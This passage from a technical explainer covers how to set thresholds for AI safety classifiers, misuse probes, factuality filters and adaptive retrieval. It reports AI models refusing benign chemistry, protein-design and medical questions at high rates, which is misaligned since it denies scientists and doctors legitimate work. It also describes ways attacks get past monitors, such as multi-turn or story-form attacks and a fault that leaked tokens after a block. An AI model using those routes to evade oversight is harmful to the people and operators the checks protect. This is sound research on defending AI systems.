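A low average rate of false flags can hide a high rate for one group of users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this type, the predecessor of the one from Cunningham and colleagues. One classifier scored the user's input, another scored Claude's output as it appeared, and a high score from either blocked the exchange. The version built against chemical weapons raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations.

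Chemists fared much worse. On 1,000 chemistry-related conversations from a public collection, the classifiers blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that Claude itself refused. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Sharma and colleagues suggested that the classifiers lacked the expertise to judge difficult technical text. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes while stopping as many attacks, which supports that explanation.

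Newer models still have this problem. In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models the same protein-design prompts, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Some refusals may have been right, since two thirds of the prompts involved toxins or proteins from dangerous pathogens. The study's score rises when a model refuses risky prompts and falls when it refuses benign ones, which separates accuracy from caution. Grok 4.20 had the best score, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting risky prompts, so its extra refusals mostly fell on legitimate work.

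*SciHazard* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected benign scientific queries more often than harmful ones, at 74.8% and 54.5%. GPT-5.4 rejected 26% of the benign queries. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 17.4% of one set of medical exam questions and 99.4% of rare-disease cases. Benchmark questions aren't a sample of what scientists and doctors ask in their work, so the refusal rates they see may be different.

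Filters for factual errors have an uneven effect too. When Cherian and colleagues applied a single threshold to thousands of short biographies, the filter's reliability varied with how many people read the subject's Wikipedia page. They then adjusted the thresholds so that the filter met its reliability guarantee at every level of popularity, and it kept fewer claims about obscure people, whose missing facts are the hardest for a reader to find elsewhere.

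### When a hard filter is the cheaper error

Some misses do so much harm that an operator should accept many false flags to prevent one. Sharma and colleagues worried that a model could guide a non-expert through making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is a serious attempt. Raising the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points would then add about 380 refusals for each attempt. If each refusal wastes half an hour, the total is 190 hours, which seems a small loss for a good chance of stopping the attempt.

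Compounding also helps the filter, which can miss many single questions and still make a whole project very unlikely to succeed. A non-expert needs detailed, correct answers at most steps of a long process and can't easily recognise a wrong one. In an illustrative calculation, Sharma and colleagues assumed that an attacker gets a detailed answer 60% of the time, based on the most successful person who tried to break their prototype. If the steps are independent, the chance of detailed answers at all ten steps of a process is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

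Irreversible actions call for similar caution. When an agent is about to delete a database or send a large payment, missing an error may cause permanent damage, while a false alarm usually only delays the action until someone can approve it.

A hard filter is also the better choice when the remedy would reveal what the system has to withhold. Correction or resampling may give an attacker a more usable answer, and searching the web to check a passage that contains a patient's name may disclose the name. A block can also leak text if it acts too slowly. When Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders to attack their prototype, one reported attack at first looked completely successful because a fault let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the text.

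An indiscriminate filter isn't justified even when the stakes are high. The prototype withstood an estimated 3,000 hours of attacks, but it refused about 44% of Claude's traffic, which its developers called impractical. For the later chemical-weapons version, they listed permitted topics as well as forbidden ones and generated training examples of both. With that version in place, the system refused 95% of attacks of kinds left out of training, compared with 14% for Claude alone. Without the examples of permitted topics, the classifiers caught far fewer attacks, because the operator had to raise the threshold for flagging to avoid blocking harmless requests.

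Evidence from biology also suggests that a narrow filter can spare most legitimate users. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models on dangerous and benign questions and found that models can refuse more of the dangerous ones without refusing more biology questions in general. Most models answered the large majority of the benign questions, although the boundary between benign and dangerous information still needs to be defined better.

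## Setting thresholds when there are several possible actions

A hard filter needs only one threshold because it either keeps an item or removes it. A system that can also search, ask a person or call another model needs a rule for which scores justify each action. One option is to assign a loss to every outcome and choose the action with the lowest expected loss.

### The expected-cost rule

Suppose a calibrated detector gives an item a probability p of being bad. Let L(a, bad) be the cost of taking action a when the item is bad, and L(a, good) the cost when it is good. The expected cost of the action is

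p·L(a, bad) + (1 − p)·L(a, good)

and the system takes whichever action makes this smallest.

Each action's expected loss is a straight line in p, from L(a, good) at p = 0 to L(a, bad) at p = 1. Two different lines cross at most once, so a choice between two actions needs at most one threshold. If an action has the lowest expected loss at two values of p, it also has the lowest everywhere between them, because a straight line that is no lower at either value can't be lower in between. Each action is therefore best over at most one unbroken range of scores. Three actions need at most two thresholds, and k actions need at most k − 1, or fewer if some actions are never best.

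Only relative costs matter. Doubling every cost leaves the thresholds where they were, so an operator can measure everything in units of one search.

### Passing, checking or deleting a claim

Suppose passing a false claim has a loss of 10, deleting a true one has a loss of 6, and correct decisions have a loss of 0. If p is the probability that a claim is false, passing it has an expected loss of 10p and deleting it has an expected loss of 6(1 − p). These are equal at p = 6/16 = 0.375, so if there is no other option, the system should delete claims with p above 0.375 and pass the rest.

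Now add a search that incurs a loss of 1 and catches 80% of false claims, and assume for now that it never rejects a true one. Checking a true claim then incurs a loss of 1. Checking a false claim incurs a loss of 1 plus a 20% chance of losing 10, for an expected loss of 3. The expected loss from checking is therefore 1 + 2p.

Checking has a lower expected loss than passing when 1 + 2p < 10p, which means p > 0.125. It has a lower expected loss than deleting when 1 + 2p < 6 − 6p, which means p < 0.625. The system should pass claims with p below 0.125, check those between 0.125 and 0.625, and delete those above 0.625. For the birth year with a 40% chance of being false, the expected loss would be 4.0 for passing, 3.6 for deleting and 1.8 for checking.

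If the search costs c and catches a share r of false claims, the lower threshold is c/(10r) and the upper one is (6 − c)/(16 − 10r). Some examples:

| Search | Pass below | Delete above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Costs 1, catches 80% | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Costs 0.1, catches 80% | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Costs 2, catches 80% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Costs 1, catches 95% | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Costs 1, catches 50% | 0.20 | 0.45 |
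| Costs 1, catches 80%, also rejects 10% of true claims | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Costs 3, catches 80% | Not worth using | Not worth using |
| Costs 1, catches 25% | Not worth using | Not worth using |

A search saves the most at p = 0.375, where passing and deleting both cost 3.75. If it isn't worth running there, it isn't worth running anywhere. When the search also rejects a share e of true claims, it is worth using at some score only if

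c < 3.75 × (r − e)

A search that catches 80% of false claims and never rejects a true one is therefore worth up to 3. It would be worth nothing if it rejected true claims as often as false ones. Even if the 80% search used no resources, deletion would still be better above p = 0.75, where the harm from the false claims the search misses outweighs the benefit of the true ones it saves.

These figures leave out the benefit of finding the right answer. Suppose that replacing a false claim with a correct one gains the reader 6, the same amount the reader loses when a true claim is deleted. If the search finds the right fact for more than five in eight of the false claims it catches, searching has a lower expected loss than deleting at every score, so the system never has to delete a claim without searching first.

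The same calculation can include more actions. Suppose a reviewer costs 2 and is always right. Asking the reviewer has a lower expected cost than searching when p is above 0.5, and a lower expected cost than deleting when p is below 0.67. The system would then pass claims with p below 0.125, search when p is between 0.125 and 0.5, ask the reviewer when p is between 0.5 and 0.67, and delete the rest. If the reviewer cost more than 2.25, asking would never have the lowest expected cost.

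The calculation assumes that the search works equally well on every claim. It might catch only 40% of false claims about an obscure person, and then it would be worth running only between 0.25 and 0.42. An operator who knows which topics have poor sources can use separate thresholds for them.

### Chow's reject rule

Checking a false claim leads to a higher average loss than checking a true one, because the search may miss the error. Chow's 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, covers the simpler case in which the third action has the same loss whether the claim is true or false. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits that paper with the cost-based model of rejection.

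*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a rule for two classes when a wrong classification has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c. The classifier should label an item bad if p, the probability that it is bad, is above 1 − c, label it good if p is below c, and reject it in between. If c is 0.2, it rejects items with p between 0.2 and 0.8. If c is 0.5 or more, rejecting never lowers the expected loss, because the more likely label is wrong at most half the time.

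Chow also found that the slope of a curve of errors against rejections equals the rejection threshold, so each further rejection prevents fewer errors, as *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains. If a system rejects every item with more than a 40% chance of error, lowering the threshold slightly to reject another 100 items prevents about 40 errors. At a threshold of 5%, another 100 rejections prevent only about 5. An operator with accurate probabilities can also use this relation to work out the error rate from the rejection rates, without labels.

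### When the number of checks is fixed

An operator may have a fixed number of checks instead of a price for each, such as a team that can review 150 claims a day. Before subtracting its price, an 80% check on a claim is worth 8p up to p = 0.375 and 6 − 8p above that, so the team should review the claims with p closest to 0.375. If 300 claims a day fall between 0.125 and 0.625, the operator can raise the assumed price of a check until the range contains only 150. At a price of 2, for example, the range would run from 0.25 to 0.50.

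A different policy, reviewing the highest scores first, is right for a system that passes everything it doesn't review, such as a monitor that alerts people but never blocks. A check in such a system is worth 8p at every score, so the claims most likely to be false are the most valuable to check.

Kramár and colleagues set both thresholds directly from labelled data. Their simplest method sends every request that scores within a fixed distance of the probe's threshold to a stronger model. This is optimal only when the best range is symmetric around that threshold. In the example, the range is symmetric with an 80% search, but with a 95% search it should run from 0.11 to 0.77, which extends much further above 0.375 than below it.

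Their better method starts by sending every example to the stronger model. It then gradually moves examples to the probe, starting with the lowest and highest scores and working inward. At each step, it moves examples from whichever end adds less error per model call avoided. The method uses the stronger model's measured errors, so it doesn't require that model to always be right.

A budget may fall between two available settings. If one pair of thresholds sends 4% of requests to the stronger model and another sends 10%, choosing between the pairs at random with equal probability sends 7%. Kramár and colleagues show that random choice is never necessary when the only goal is to minimise error. They also warn that an attacker can exploit the randomness by repeating a request until it gets through.

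If the operator can't estimate how harmful each kind of error is, *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes choosing the thresholds while limiting how often the classifier abstains. Operators can also keep the workload steady by reviewing a fixed share of recent traffic, but the threshold then rises during a wave of attacks, when more requests need review.

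### How three developers chose their thresholds

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind minimised a weighted average of error rates. They gave false flags on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false flags on benign security questions a weight of 2. The team wanted almost no flags on ordinary traffic but could accept occasional flags on benign security questions. Those questions had no validation set, so their weight affected how the team compared detectors but not where it set the thresholds.

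The weights count the false-flag rate ten times as heavily as the missed-attack rate. But ordinary prompts far outnumber attacks, so one missed attack changes its rate much more than one false flag does. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a miss counts as about 100 times as bad as a false flag. If one in 10,000 is an attack, it counts as about 1,000 times as bad. With fixed weights, this ratio changes whenever attacks become more or less common.

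The team first gave missed attacks a weight of 1 and raised it to 5 after seeing how many attacks got through. The results for its selected probe design show how much this mattered:

| Error | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| False flags on ordinary short prompts | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| False flags on long harmless prompts | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| False flags on short benign security questions | 2.0% | 6.7% |
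| Missed short attacks | 17% | 9% |
| Missed long attacks | 10% | 3% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 39% | 26% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 70% | 42% |

The weights were thus chosen partly by trial and error. This is reasonable when nobody can say in advance how much damage a missed cyberattack would do, but another operator shouldn't treat 50, 5 and 2 as measured values.

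Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic instead set the thresholds of their refusing classifiers to flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This method requires no labels and no estimates of how much harm each kind of error does. The flag rate approximates the false positive rate only if almost none of those conversations deserve a refusal, and it will be similar on live traffic only if that traffic resembles WildChat. Three systems set up this way refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of live traffic, which is below the 0.1% target.

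A fixed flag rate also limits recall. If 0.2% of requests are attacks, a detector that flags 0.1% of requests can catch at most half of them. An operator can find the trade-off that a flag rate implies by labeling conversations that score just above the threshold. If one in ten is an attack, the operator is accepting nine wrongful refusals to stop one more attack, which treats a miss as about nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

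The same team set the threshold for the first stage of its cascade much lower, so that it flagged the vast majority of known attacks. The expected-cost rule also gives a low threshold for a stage that only escalates.

Reflection AI, another AI developer, limited the share of harmless sessions that receive any flag. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's probe for agents. The researchers divided each agent session into chunks, such as a single request, action or explanation, and set thresholds that flagged at most 1% or 5% of harmless validation sessions. They counted whole sessions because one false flag can interrupt all of the work. The average test session had about 15 harmless chunks, so a 5% false positive rate per chunk could flag more than half of the harmless sessions.

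User requests and model responses had different typical scores, so Alfano and colleagues gave each its own threshold. They then moved the two thresholds together until the share of flagged sessions met the limit.

This choice assumes that later sessions resemble the validation sessions in length and content. At the 5% setting, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test data and flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions, close to the target. With the same thresholds, it flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions but 5.7% of 750 benign security requests. At the 1% setting, it flagged 0.09% of the coding sessions and 2.0% of the security requests, twice the target.

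Gao reports a larger miss, in which thresholds meant to flag at most 10% of harmless cases flagged 19% to 20% in an agent test. A gap that large would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same source, so the two sets probably differed. Small calibration sets can instead lead to thresholds that are too high. On another dataset, Gao had 69 harmless calibration items, and being confident of a 5% limit meant setting the threshold at the highest score among them. The activation monitor then flagged 1% of harmless test items and caught only half of the cases it was meant to find.

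### Conformal risk control

A threshold that meets its target on labelled data can miss it in use, partly because of chance variation in the sample. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows how to allow for this. It generalises the conformal approach behind Mohri and Hashimoto's claim filter, which controls how often any false claim survives. The generalised method can also limit other losses, such as the average share of false claims that a detector misses.

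The operator chooses a loss with a known maximum B that never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious. The method then takes the least cautious threshold for which

(total loss on n calibration items + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest average loss the operator will accept. Adding B allows for the worst possible loss on the next item. Suppose there are 499 labelled answers, the maximum loss is 1 and the target is 10%. The total loss on those answers can then be at most 49, which is an average of 9.8%. With only eight labelled answers, even a total loss of zero gives 1/9, or 11%, so the system has to use its most cautious setting.

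The expected loss on the next item is therefore at most α. Like the claim filter's guarantee, this holds even if the scores are poor. But the guarantee applies to the average over possible calibration sets and new items, not to a particular item, a group of users or the one threshold in use. When Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% target for missed pixels in images of gut polyps, the average over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%.

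Stricter versions limit the chance of choosing a bad threshold. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters claims from models that process images and text, chooses the least cautious threshold whose upper confidence bound on the risk meets the target. Testing many thresholds makes this harder. *IntroConformal* calculates that testing each one separately at a 10% target controls the risk for all of them together only at a level of up to 17%.

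All of these guarantees require the calibration data to represent later use. Conformal risk control formally requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration items and the new item is equally likely. Changing the model can break this condition. Chen and colleagues set thresholds using claims from GPT-4 and applied them to answers from a smaller open model. Accuracy could fall below the target, with the largest drop on mathematics problems. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, moved thresholds from one dataset to another in 16 cases where the model's own error rate exceeded the target. The system missed the target in 14. Attackers also break exchangeability deliberately when they adapt to the detector.

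Because the guarantee requires that more caution never increase the loss, it excludes one obvious target, the error rate among the answers a system still gives. If the ten highest-confidence answers contain one error and the next ten contain none, keeping only the top ten raises the error rate from 5% to 10%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantee to this case by adding a margin. The margin depends on how far the chosen threshold moves when one calibration item is left out, and it is small when the model ranks its answers well.

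A rule that chooses among three actions may need two thresholds, but the basic method sets only one. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, uses the basic method for its single hallucination threshold. Its omission check has two settings, so *CARE* chooses them with Learn-Then-Test, which tests candidate pairs in a fixed order. An operator could also fix the gap between two thresholds and move them together, as Alfano and colleagues did, provided the loss still never rises as both become more cautious.

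If a model is wrong too often, no threshold can meet a strict target without withholding many answers. With an error rate μ above the target α, a system that can only answer or abstain has to withhold at least a share

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of its answers, as Kotte shows for losses with a maximum of 1. At a 24% error rate and a 10% target, this is 15.6%, even if the detector ranks every wrong answer below every right one. A search that corrects some of the wrong answers lowers μ itself, and the system then has less to withhold.

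### What miscalibrated scores do to the rule

The expected-cost rule depends only on which side of each threshold p falls. In the example, the system deletes a claim whether its probability of being false is 0.75 or 0.90, so confusing those two values does no harm. Small errors near a threshold do little harm because the two neighbouring actions have nearly the same expected cost there.

Having a search available also makes the system less sensitive to moderate miscalibration, although a large error can still make it skip the search. Suppose a claim has a 30% chance of being false. A score of 0.5 would do no harm, because the system searches at both 0.3 and 0.5. If the system could only pass or delete, it would delete the claim at 0.5, at an expected cost of 4.2 instead of 3.0 for passing it. At a score of 0.7, the system deletes the claim even with a search available, at an expected cost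 of 4.2 instead of 1.6 for searching.

Some scores are wrong by far more than this. Across six open models and eight datasets, Kotte found average confidence of 74% to 97% and error rates of 3% to 80%. The models were most overconfident where they made the most errors. If a model reports 90% confidence in answers that are wrong 80% of the time, the rule uses p = 0.1 and passes them. Each of these answers has an expected loss of 8, compared with 2.6 for a search.

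The right thresholds also change with the base rate. In the earlier example, half the dates in the test set were false, but only 10% are false in use. The system therefore has to search when the score is between 0.56 and 0.94, which corresponds to a true probability between 0.125 and 0.625. With the old thresholds, it would search for many dates that it should pass and delete many that it should search for.

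An operator can fix this without recalibrating the whole scale by finding the scores at which 12.5% and 62.5% of claims are false, as long as higher scores still mean a higher chance of error. With 200 labelled claims near the lower threshold, the standard error of the 12.5% estimate is about 2.3 percentage points. The operator can also skip probabilities and choose the pair of cut-offs with the lowest total cost on labelled data. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* cites experiments in which this kind of approach did better than Chow's rule on real datasets, where the exact probabilities are unknown.

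A single pair of thresholds can still be wrong for part of the traffic. If the detector overstates the risk for chemistry questions and understates it for biographies, moving the thresholds to suit one makes them worse for the other. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. An operator could similarly set separate thresholds for each topic or type of claim, but this is worthwhile only where there are enough labelled examples to set them.

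## Searching for evidence when the model is unsure

The expected-cost rule sends claims with middling scores to a search. Systems usually do this with adaptive retrieval, in which the model answers from memory unless a signal suggests that it lacks the knowledge. In that case, the system fetches documents and the model writes the passage again with the documents in its input. Many question-answering systems instead search for every question, which is simpler and needs no detector. Adaptive retrieval is worth using only if it uses fewer resources than searching every time or gives more accurate answers, and on some standard test sets it does neither.

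### From a doubtful draft to a rewritten passage

*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2023) introduced FLARE, an early system that works one sentence at a time. The model drafts the next sentence from memory, and the system keeps it if every token has a probability above a threshold. Otherwise, the system turns the draft into a search query, puts the documents it finds before the user's question, and has the model write the sentence again. Earlier sentences don't change, and the documents from each new search replace the old ones so that the input doesn't grow too long.

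The draft makes a better query than the text before it, because it contains what the model is about to claim. Jiang and colleagues tested this using a version of FLARE that searched at every sentence, on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions each require two linked facts. Its answers exactly matched the reference on 48.8% of questions when it searched with the drafted sentence, and on 39.0% when it searched with the previous sentence.

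But the draft may contain the error that the search should fix. *SeaKR* (Yao, Qi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that drafted "7 July 1929" as the birth date of the film director Alejandro Jodorowsky. A search for that sentence could favour pages that mention 7 July. SeaKR and FLARE therefore remove low-probability tokens from the query, which raised FLARE's score from 48.8% to 51.0%. FLARE can also have a model write a question about the doubtful part, such as "When was Jodorowsky born?", which worked about as well.

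In the Jodorowsky case, the top search result was about funding for one of his films. The second gave his real birth date, 17 February 1929. SeaKR has the model try each of the top three results and keeps the one that leaves the model least uncertain, which here was the second. One risk is that a page repeating the model's mistake might also lower its uncertainty.

The system can read its signal at several points. FLARE reads it after each drafted sentence, which suits a biography with one doubtful date. Probing-RAG, which uses probes, reads it after a complete draft answer. A system can also read the signal from the question alone, which avoids generating a draft but can't show which part of a long answer is doubtful.

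### Four triggers

FLARE's trigger, a low token probability, requires no training and no access to activations. Like token entropy, it doesn't distinguish doubt about the fact from doubt about the wording. With GPT-3.5, Jiang and colleagues got good results when 40% to 80% of sentences triggered a search. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require common sense, FLARE scored 77.3%, compared with 72.9% for the model without search and 68.6% with one search per question. Accuracy on StrategyQA fell once more than half of the sentences triggered a search.

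SeaKR samples the next step of the answer 20 times and runs a search if the samples' activations differ too much. This resembles semantic entropy, which compares the samples' meanings instead. To measure the difference, SeaKR takes each sample's middle-layer activations at the token that ends the text, puts the dot products of all pairs of these vectors in a matrix, and computes the determinant. For two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, the determinant is 1 − cos²θ, which is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. With Llama-2 7B on HotpotQA, SeaKR gave the exact answer to 27.9% of questions, compared with 18.4% without search and 21.4% with a search at every step.

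*Probing-RAG* (Baek, Chang and colleagues, 2024) placed small neural networks, called probes, on every second layer of Gemma 2B, starting from the sixth. Each probe takes as input the average activations over the draft's reasoning and answer. The system adds up the probes' outputs and searches if the total favours searching. The probes were trained on 26,060 drafts, half of them correct. The model had written some drafts with documents and some without, so the system can use the probes again after a search to decide whether to run another. Most of the probes classified about 70% of drafts correctly. Across five datasets, answer accuracy averaged 35.8%, compared with 29.2% without search and 27.4% with one search per question. The system skipped the search for 57% of questions and averaged 0.8 searches per question. With Mistral 7B, its lead over a single search was smaller, at 34.7% to 32.4%.

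In *CTRLA*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a system that uses directions in the model's activations. To find a confidence direction, they ran the same statements through the model twice, telling it to pretend to be a confident person and then an unconfident one. They subtracted one set of activations from the other and took the direction along which the differences varied most. While the model writes, the system computes the dot product of each token's activations with this direction and averages it over the layers. It searches for evidence if the average is too low for any token that carries new information.

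CtrlA finds an honesty direction in the same way and adds a small multiple of it to the activations, so that the model responds more often that it doesn't know. The confidence score can stay high for such a response, so CtrlA also searches whenever the text looks like a refusal. With Mistral 7B, CtrlA answered 76.4% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 53.8% without search and 62.7% with one search per question. It ran an average of 2.0 searches per question on 2WikiMultihopQA and 3.3 on HotpotQA.

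All four systems have results on 2WikiMultihopQA. The figures are the share of questions with exactly the reference answer.

| System | Model | No search | One search per question | Search at every sentence or step | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | GPT-3.5 | 28.2% | 39.4% | 39.0% | 51.0% |
| SeaKR | Llama-2 7B | 14.6% | 16.9% | 18.9% | 30.2% |
| Probing-RAG | Gemma 2B | 22.6% | 22.8% | Not tested | 24.2% |
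| CtrlA | Llama-2 7B | 14.6% | 16.9% | 18.9% | 34.3% |

The triggers account for only part of these gains, because each system also changed how it searched. When Yao and colleagues made SeaKR search at every step and changed nothing else, its score fell only from 31.4% to 29.0% on a sample of these questions, and from 25.6% to 25.4% on Natural Questions. Choosing the best of three documents contributed about as much as the trigger, or slightly more.

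In the Probing-RAG tests on HotpotQA, Gemma 2B answered 28.0% of questions correctly from memory and 28.2% with one search. Baek and colleagues found that a single search preserved about 74% of the model's correct answers from memory. If that rate holds for the test questions, the search kept about 20.7 of the 28 points and added 7.5 new ones. A perfect trigger that only chose between the two answers would then reach 35.5%. Probing-RAG reached 39.4%, so some of its gain must have come from repeated searches or better queries.

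The choice of search source affected CtrlA's accuracy more than the honesty adjustment did. On PopQA, a question set with many obscure subjects, CtrlA scored 61.8% when it could search the web and 43.7% when it had only a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Turning off the honesty adjustment lowered its accuracy with web search to 58.5%.

### Comparison with plain uncertainty and constant searching

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk et al., 2025) compared 35 methods using the same model (Llama 3.1 8B), the same search engine over Wikipedia, and the same 500 questions from each of six datasets. Eight were published adaptive systems. The other 27 were general uncertainty estimates, such as the highest token entropy in a draft answer, combined with a simple classifier that decided which scores should trigger a search.

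In the table, accuracy is the share of answers that contain the reference answer, and the average number of searches per question is in brackets. "Repeated search" refers to IRCoT, which searches again after each reasoning step until it has an answer.

| Dataset | No search | One search | Repeated search | FLARE | Highest token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 47.8% (2.7) | 45.0% (2.1) | 50.6% (0.73) |
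| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 26.8% (2.7) | 23.8% (2.1) | 31.2% (1.00) |
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 60.8% (2.7) | 64.8% (1.4) | 65.0% (0.22) |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 45.4% (4.4) | 42.4% (2.9) | 37.6% (0.95) |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 43.8% (3.5) | 37.2% (4.1) | 41.4% (0.99) |
| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 13.8% (4.1) | 9.0% (3.1) | 10.0% (1.00) |

The entropy trigger clearly helps on TriviaQA, where the model can answer most questions without searching. The system searches for about a fifth of the questions and does better than either fixed policy. On SQuAD and the last three datasets, it searches for nearly every question, so its accuracy is almost the same as with one search per question. It also takes two model calls instead of one, because the model first writes a draft that the system then discards. Questions in the last three datasets combine several facts, so they benefit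 more from repeated searching than from a better decision about whether to search.

SeaKR had the strongest signal on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.78 for separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, compared with 0.71 for highest token entropy. But its threshold was so low that it searched for every TriviaQA question, so the better ranking saved no searches. SeaKR also averaged 10 to 15 model calls per question across the six datasets.

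The published systems also ranked differently. SeaKR had beaten FLARE by a wide margin on 2WikiMultihopQA in Yao and colleagues' tests, but here it scored 39.8% to FLARE's 42.4%. Operators should expect to repeat the comparison with their own model and documents. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained the uncertainty triggers on one dataset and used them on another, accuracy usually fell by less than 4%, but the triggers tended to start searches more often.

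These models are small by current standards. A larger one would answer more questions correctly without searching, which makes skipping searches more attractive. It would probably also be less affected by irrelevant documents, so unnecessary searches would do less damage.

### When to search every time

Suppose that writing an answer costs g, and that searching and reading the results costs c. Searching for every question costs g + c. A system that drafts first and then searches for a share s of questions costs

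g + s(g + c)

because it has to write those answers twice. This is cheaper only if s is below c/(g + c). If a search costs as much as an answer, the system has to skip more than half of its searches to save anything. The entropy trigger passes this test on TriviaQA, at 22%, but fails it on Natural Questions, at 73%. Reading the signal from the question alone removes the wasted draft. The cost is then g + sc, which is lower than the cost of constant searching whenever the system skips any searches, apart from the small cost of the detector.

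Accuracy gives a different threshold. Let p be the probability that the model's own answer is wrong, f the chance that a search fixes a wrong answer, and h the chance that it spoils a right one. Searching makes a correct final answer more likely only if

p > h / (f + h)

In the HotpotQA calculation for Gemma 2B, a single search spoiled 26% of right answers (h) and fixed about 10% of wrong ones (f), so it was worth running only when the model's answer had more than a 71% chance of being wrong. If a search instead fixes 60% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, the threshold drops to about 8%. Few questions may fall below that, and a detector with ordinary errors will struggle to identify them. It is then better to search on every question, unless searches are expensive.

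The same holds when the information can't be in the model's training data, as with a company's internal documents or yesterday's news. The model's confidence may be misleading in these cases, because facts may have changed since it was trained.

### Deciding before an agent calls a tool

Agents face this choice many times in one task, with calculators and code as well as search engines. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 18 task types, each with easy, medium and hard versions. An easy task might be to name the capital of France, and a hard one to answer a question about an invented entity that only the tool has information on. Six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters called tools far too often. For example, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

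Telling the models that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly cut tool calls by 0.46 per task but lowered accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, as the models skipped useful calls along with useless ones. Asking them to reason about whether they needed a tool hurt the Llama models even more, which wrote that they would call one and then didn't produce a valid call. Accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

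Sun and colleagues then trained a probe to make the decision. They had each model attempt 900 tasks without tools and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed. The probe is a logistic regression on the activations from all layers at the last token of the prompt. Its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96. It was between 0.83 and 0.91 on tasks of medium difficulty, which are a better test because easy and hard tasks may be simple to tell apart by appearance.

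The system writes the first sentence of the model's reply based on the probe's score. If the score is low, the reply begins "I can solve this directly without using a tool." If it is high, the reply begins with a sentence stating that the model needs a tool. On average, this cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The Llama models often did not follow the opening sentence, and controlling them required forcing the format of the answer or the tool call. On Search-o1, a separate benchmark for search agents, the method cut search calls by up to 56% without lowering accuracy.

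The probe predicts whether the model will fail without a tool, which isn't quite the same as whether a tool will help. The difference matters little in a benchmark that supplies the right tool for each task, but more on the open web, where a search may find nothing or something false. Li and colleagues' experiment with agents showed a similar gap.

### Correct answers that a search overturns

Baek and colleagues measured this harm on questions that Gemma 2B had answered correctly from memory. After one search, the model got 15% to 30% of them wrong, depending on the dataset. With Probing-RAG, which skipped many of those searches, it got 3% to 10% wrong.

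| Dataset | Right answers lost after one search | Right answers lost with Probing-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 26.2% | 9.4% |
| Natural Questions | 24.0% | 7.4% |
| TriviaQA | 18.0% | 9.0% |
| MuSiQue | 29.6% | 3.6% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 15.0% | 3.4% |

Rates this high are partly due to the very small model and a search engine that matches keywords. But the TriviaQA result for Llama 3.1 8B is in the same direction, since searching for every question lowered accuracy from 63.6% to 61.0%.

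Searching can also turn a correct refusal into a wrong answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of which had no answer. Some of the unanswerable questions asked about the future, some rested on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and others left out necessary context. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but on the unanswerable ones it lowered the share of responses that correctly withheld an answer from 54.7% to 47.7%. The cost per correct response doubled.

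More searching made this worse. As Xie and colleagues raised the limit for the model o4-mini from 0 to 19 rounds of search, its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven rounds, while its performance on unanswerable questions kept declining.

### Confident errors that never trigger a search

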